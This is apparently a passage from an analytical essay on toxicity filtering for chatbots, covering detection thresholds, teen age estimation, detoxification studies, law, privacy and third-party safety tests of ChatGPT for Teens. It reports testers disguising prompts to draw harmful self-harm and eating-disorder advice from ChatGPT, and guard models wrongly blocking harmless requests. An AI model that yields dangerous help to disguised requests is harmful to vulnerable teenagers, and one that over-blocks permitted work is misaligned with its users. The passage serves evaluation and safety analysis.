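$$p>\frac{c}{c+h}.$$

If letting a toxic reply through is as bad as wrongly blocking a harmless one, the detector should block replies whose probability of being toxic is above 0.5. If letting a toxic reply through is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.1. This supports a lower threshold for anyone whom an insult would hurt more.

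But wrongly blocking a reply can also do more harm to a vulnerable user. A gay teenager who asks how to come out to his parents may have nobody else to ask, and detectors are known to flag harmless sentences that contain the word "gay". If both $h$ and $c$ are three times as high for him as for an adult, the threshold should stay the same. A stricter threshold protects him only if the harm from insults increases by a larger factor than the harm from lost answers.

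Age-based thresholds also require the company to know each user's age. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a version of ChatGPT, launched on 18 August, that applies stronger safeguards to users who give their age as 13 to 17 or whom the system estimates to be under 18. The estimate draws on signals such as account age, when someone is active and what they discuss.

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 users are minors, and the system recognizes 90 percent of them but mistakes 5 percent of adults for minors. It would correctly restrict 90 minors, miss 10 and restrict 45 adults. A third of the people in teen mode would be adults.

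Adults mistakenly placed in teen mode can verify their age and have the restrictions removed, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026). A 13-year-old who has registered as an adult has little reason to report the mistake. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* found that test accounts registered to adults never switched to teen mode over many days, even after testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. OpenAI responded that it deliberately relies on several signals instead of one statement and may need up to two weeks, according to Fried's *Not safe for kids* (2026). During that time, users get some added protection, though less than in teen mode.

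A single strict threshold for everyone would avoid guessing users' ages, but it would cause more false alarms for adults. This seems the better choice for unrequested insults, because few adults want them. Age matters more for material that adults have good reasons to seek, such as frank discussion of drugs or sex.

### Could developers train the toxicity out?

If training could remove toxicity completely, nobody would need a detector. Two studies from 2026 suggest that this is still hard.

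Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDetox*, estimated which of a language model's attention heads were most responsible for toxic text and shifted those heads' outputs while the model was writing. Attention heads are the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Two people rated text from Llama 3 8B without knowing which method had produced it. Average toxicity fell from 0.240 to 0.184, so about three-quarters of it remained. With only 60 outputs in the sample, a difference of this size could be due to chance.

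Stronger steering removed more toxicity but made the text less fluent. On one collection of toxic sentences, a detector's average toxicity score for the model was 0.475 without steering. A moderate setting lowered toxicity to 0.364 and reduced fluency, as rated by another model, slightly from 1.47 to 1.37. At the strongest setting, fluency fell to 0.45, and toxicity fell to 0.011 because the model was hardly writing sentences.

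Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Projecting Out the Malice*, edited the model's parameters instead. They compared how models processed toxic and harmless sentences, found the internal patterns most closely tied to offensive words, and removed those patterns from the parameters. This cut toxicity scores on provoking prompts by 44 to 54 percent in the Qwen3 models. A preliminary experiment helps explain why some toxicity remained. Switching off the 500 most toxic components in a small Qwen3 model lowered its average toxicity score by only 0.04, because combinations of the remaining components could still produce the same words.

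The paper's comparison with other methods unexpectedly supports checking replies. In one of these methods, the model examines its own reply for harm. On Qwen3 8B, this lowered the average toxicity score from 0.452 to 0.243, slightly better than the 0.253 achieved by editing the model's parameters. It also left the model's predictions of ordinary text almost unchanged, whereas editing made them a little worse. On Qwen3 14B, each method did better on one of the two sets of prompts.

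Both studies used small open models, and Duan and colleagues started from models without alignment training, so neither study shows how much toxicity remains in current versions of ChatGPT or Claude. But the results make it unlikely that abusive output comes from a single part of a model that could be removed.

### What detoxification cost in 2021

In 2021, Welbl and colleagues compared filtering at different stages, using a model with 1.4 billion parameters. One method removed documents from the training data if their toxicity score from Perspective API was above a limit. The strictest limit left 22 percent of the documents. Another method filtered the model's output. The model wrote up to four drafts, and the filter accepted the first one that a separate detector scored below 0.01. If no draft scored that low, the filter accepted the least toxic one.

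| Method | Non-toxic prompts with at least one toxic continuation in 25 |
|---|---|
| No filtering | 44% |
| Strictest filtering of training data | 17% |
| Choosing among drafts | 5% |
| Both | 1% |

Checking the output reduced toxicity much more than filtering the training data did, which supports the survey's conclusion. However, the detector that chose the drafts was trained on Jigsaw's labels, as was Perspective API, which measured the results, so both could easily miss the same toxic drafts.

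The researchers therefore asked people to rate the text. The raters also found the filtered models less toxic, but after strong filtering, they judged most continuations that Perspective API scored above 0.75 to be non-toxic. Among continuations scoring above 0.5 from the model with the strictest data filter, 30 percent contained the word "gay". A developer who kept lowering the score would have been removing harmless text about gay people.

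Filtering the training data also made the model worse at predicting text. Its loss, the average of $-\ln p$ over the tokens of a document, rose to about the level of an unfiltered model a third of its size. A higher loss means that the model gives the text a lower probability and is less able to write like it. The loss rose more for text about women than for text about men, and more for African American English than for the English of white Americans. Of the ethnic groups tested, filtering most damaged predictions of text about Hispanic Americans, which the model had predicted best before filtering.

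Loss barely changed when the researchers filtered drafts instead, but they show that this is little comfort. Suppose an output filter accepts every possible text with a probability of at least $\varepsilon$. The filter can then cut the probability of a text by a factor of no more than $1/\varepsilon$, so for a text of $n$ tokens, the loss per token can rise by at most

$$-\frac{\ln\varepsilon}{n}.$$

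A filter that rejected 99 of every 100 texts about actresses would raise the loss on a 100-token text by at most 0.046. A developer could easily overlook that increase, but users would notice that the model almost never wrote about actresses. To detect this kind of damage, a developer has to count how many texts the filter blocks on each subject.

### Do current filters block too much?

These results are five years old, and the model was tiny by today's standards. Newer evidence shows that over-blocking continues, but not how badly it affects particular groups. Lek and colleagues found that guard models blocked up to 27 percent of harmless requests that looked dangerous. However, they tested users' requests rather than chatbots' replies, and the requests seldom looked dangerous because of rudeness.

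Wang and colleagues warn that people could misuse methods like theirs to suppress legitimate speech and marginalized voices, but they didn't measure whether their method changed how the model wrote about different groups. Nobody seems to have repeated the 2021 comparison on a current assistant with its filters in place.

### Why companies might check anyway

A company may run a detector for reasons that have little to do with vulnerable users. An insult may drive away a customer or end up in a newspaper, as happened to DPD and Virgin Money. But manipulative answers kept people talking in the goodbye experiment, and flattery makes users trust a model more. A company that cares only about keeping users therefore has a reason to remove rude replies but little reason to remove friendly ones that do harm.

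Lawsuits are another reason to run a detector. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) mentions that Oregon sued OpenAI in November for allegedly endangering children and misleading parents about ChatGPT's safety. The allegation about misleading parents matters for any company that advertises its safeguards, because a filter that works badly can be evidence that the company broke its promise. Detection could also create a record that the company knew about a problem, so a cautious lawyer might advise against it. As of late October, though, no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or injury.

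The laws that people most often mention in this debate do not address insults. California's Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. If operators know a user is a minor, they must disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and suggestions. People injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation.

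A companion chatbot that called a girl ugly every night would break these specific rules only if it also encouraged self-harm or broke another duty. The duties towards minors also depend on the operator knowing the user's age, which gives companies some reason to avoid learning it.

European Union law is broader but no more explicit. Besides its ban on exploiting vulnerabilities, the AI Act requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. The Digital Services Act (2022) requires online platforms that minors can use to take proportionate measures for their privacy, safety and security. Protection from abuse could fall under "safety", but this act defines an online platform as a service that spreads its users' information to the public, which doesn't clearly cover a private conversation with a chatbot. Neither law gives developers a specific legal reason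 to detect rudeness.

### What the tests of ChatGPT for Teens found

ChatGPT for Teens is designed to protect minors, but rudeness is not a prominent concern in it. OpenAI lists self-harm, violence, eating disorders, dangerous activities and explicit sexual or graphic content as the main areas of higher risk, and the launch announcement doesn't mention insults. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can receive alerts in some high-risk situations.

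Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute tested more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch and rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s. Some safeguards held up, including the refusal of explicit sexual role-play. Fried reports that the testers found ChatGPT generally didn't give instructions for suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The main failures after the launch were that ChatGPT didn't refer users to crisis support in more than one in four cases where the testers thought it should, and that it still talked like a friend when teenagers treated it as one.

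A rudeness detector would miss a friendly reply that fails to give a distressed user a helpline number, because the reply contains no offensive words to flag. To find the missed referral, a detector has to identify distress in the user's message and check whether the reply responds to it.

The alerts to parents also worked poorly. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts without setting off an alert. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. Tech Times UK reported two alerts across 450 prompts in *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026).

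In Harrison Dupré (2026), *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media says the new version doesn't behave very differently from the old one. But the earlier tests ran in July and early August, and OpenAI announced a new default model for free users on 6 August, so any difference between the two rounds could come from the model as well as from teen mode.

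OpenAI told Fried that the tests don't accurately reflect how its safeguards work in practice. It said that much of the parental alert testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. That could explain some of the missing alerts, and a test on accounts that had been linked for several days but had no sensitive history would show whether it does. OpenAI also said its larger-scale data showed more hotline information reaching under-18s during the period. But an increase in referrals doesn't show how many necessary ones ChatGPT missed.

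The Center for Countering Digital Hate published its own tests in November. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026) reports that researchers set up four accounts as 13-year-olds in different countries and sent 120 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. They classed 41 percent of the replies as harmful. They then disguised the prompts that had not drawn harmful replies, which raised the share to 82 percent. By those figures, the disguises worked on about 49 of the remaining 71 prompts. Linked parent accounts received three alerts, none about eating disorders or drugs.

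The two groups seem to disagree about how readily ChatGPT gives harmful help. This may be partly because the Center counted a reply as harmful if it contained enabling information or made the behaviour seem normal, even when it also included warnings and crisis contacts. The Center also used few prompts and chose them to probe weak points, so 41 percent is not the rate an ordinary 13-year-old would encounter.

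The warnings are the most relevant detail for toxicity. PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* described the same pattern in the Center's tests a year earlier, when ChatGPT typically warned against a risky activity and then gave detailed plans for it. OpenAI said at the time that it was still working on such situations. A reply that expresses concern before giving dangerous advice is polite throughout, so a detector trained on insults would give it a low score. A guard model with a policy on self-harm and eating disorders is more likely to catch it, provided that the warning doesn't lead the model to classify the rest as safe.

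None of the failures the two groups publicized was an insult. This suggests that a company with a limited budget for protecting young users should spend most of it on preventing dangerous help and catching missed signs of distress. It doesn't show that ChatGPT never insults teenagers, because neither group was mainly looking for insults. Checking for contempt is a useful addition if the company already runs a guard model on each reply and can add a rule to its policy.

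### Privacy

Some people object that checking conversations amounts to surveillance. Users tell chatbots about illness, sex and family quarrels, and they may stop if they think someone is watching. That would be a serious loss for a teenager with nobody else to confide in.

How serious the privacy objection is depends on what the detector reads and what the company does with the result. Scoring the model's reply and then discarding the score gives the company almost no new information about the user, since its own computers just wrote that reply. Searching the user's messages for signs of suicidal thinking reveals much more. Storing flagged conversations or showing them to staff adds further risk, and Character.AI's bankruptcy showed that private chats can become an asset for sale. Estimating age also reduces privacy, because the system has to analyze when people are active and what they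 talk about.

OpenAI says it limits what it shares with parents and focuses on moments when offline support may matter most. Alerting parents may be justified when a child's life is in danger, but it would make little sense when the model gives a toxic reply, because the product is at fault, not the child. The company should receive that alert instead, and it can usually fix the problem without knowing who the user was.

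### Free expression

Another objection is that using a detector to block all toxic text is paternalistic, because it limits what adults may read. Novelists need cruel characters, comedians want roasts, and a historian may need a racist speech quoted accurately.

A toxicity detector can take the user's request into account. If it flags only contempt that the user didn't ask for, a novelist can still get dialogue for a cruel villain, and a student with a question about retirement is still protected from insults. A detector that blocks every insult is harder to defend. A company isn't obliged to write insults, but users can't easily go elsewhere when a few companies supply most of the chatbots people use and their filters make similar mistakes.

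An exception for users who ask for toxic text doesn't help people whose ordinary speech the detector mistakes for abuse, such as those who write in African American English or ask about being gay. Developers could reduce this harm by having the model redraft flagged replies instead of blocking them, and by publishing the detector's false-alarm rates for different dialects and subjects.

Adults could also choose their own threshold, because people differ widely in what they find toxic. But someone who believes he deserves contempt might turn the protection off when he needs it most. A developer could make the filter for swearing and crude jokes optional but always check for replies that tell users they are worthless or should die.
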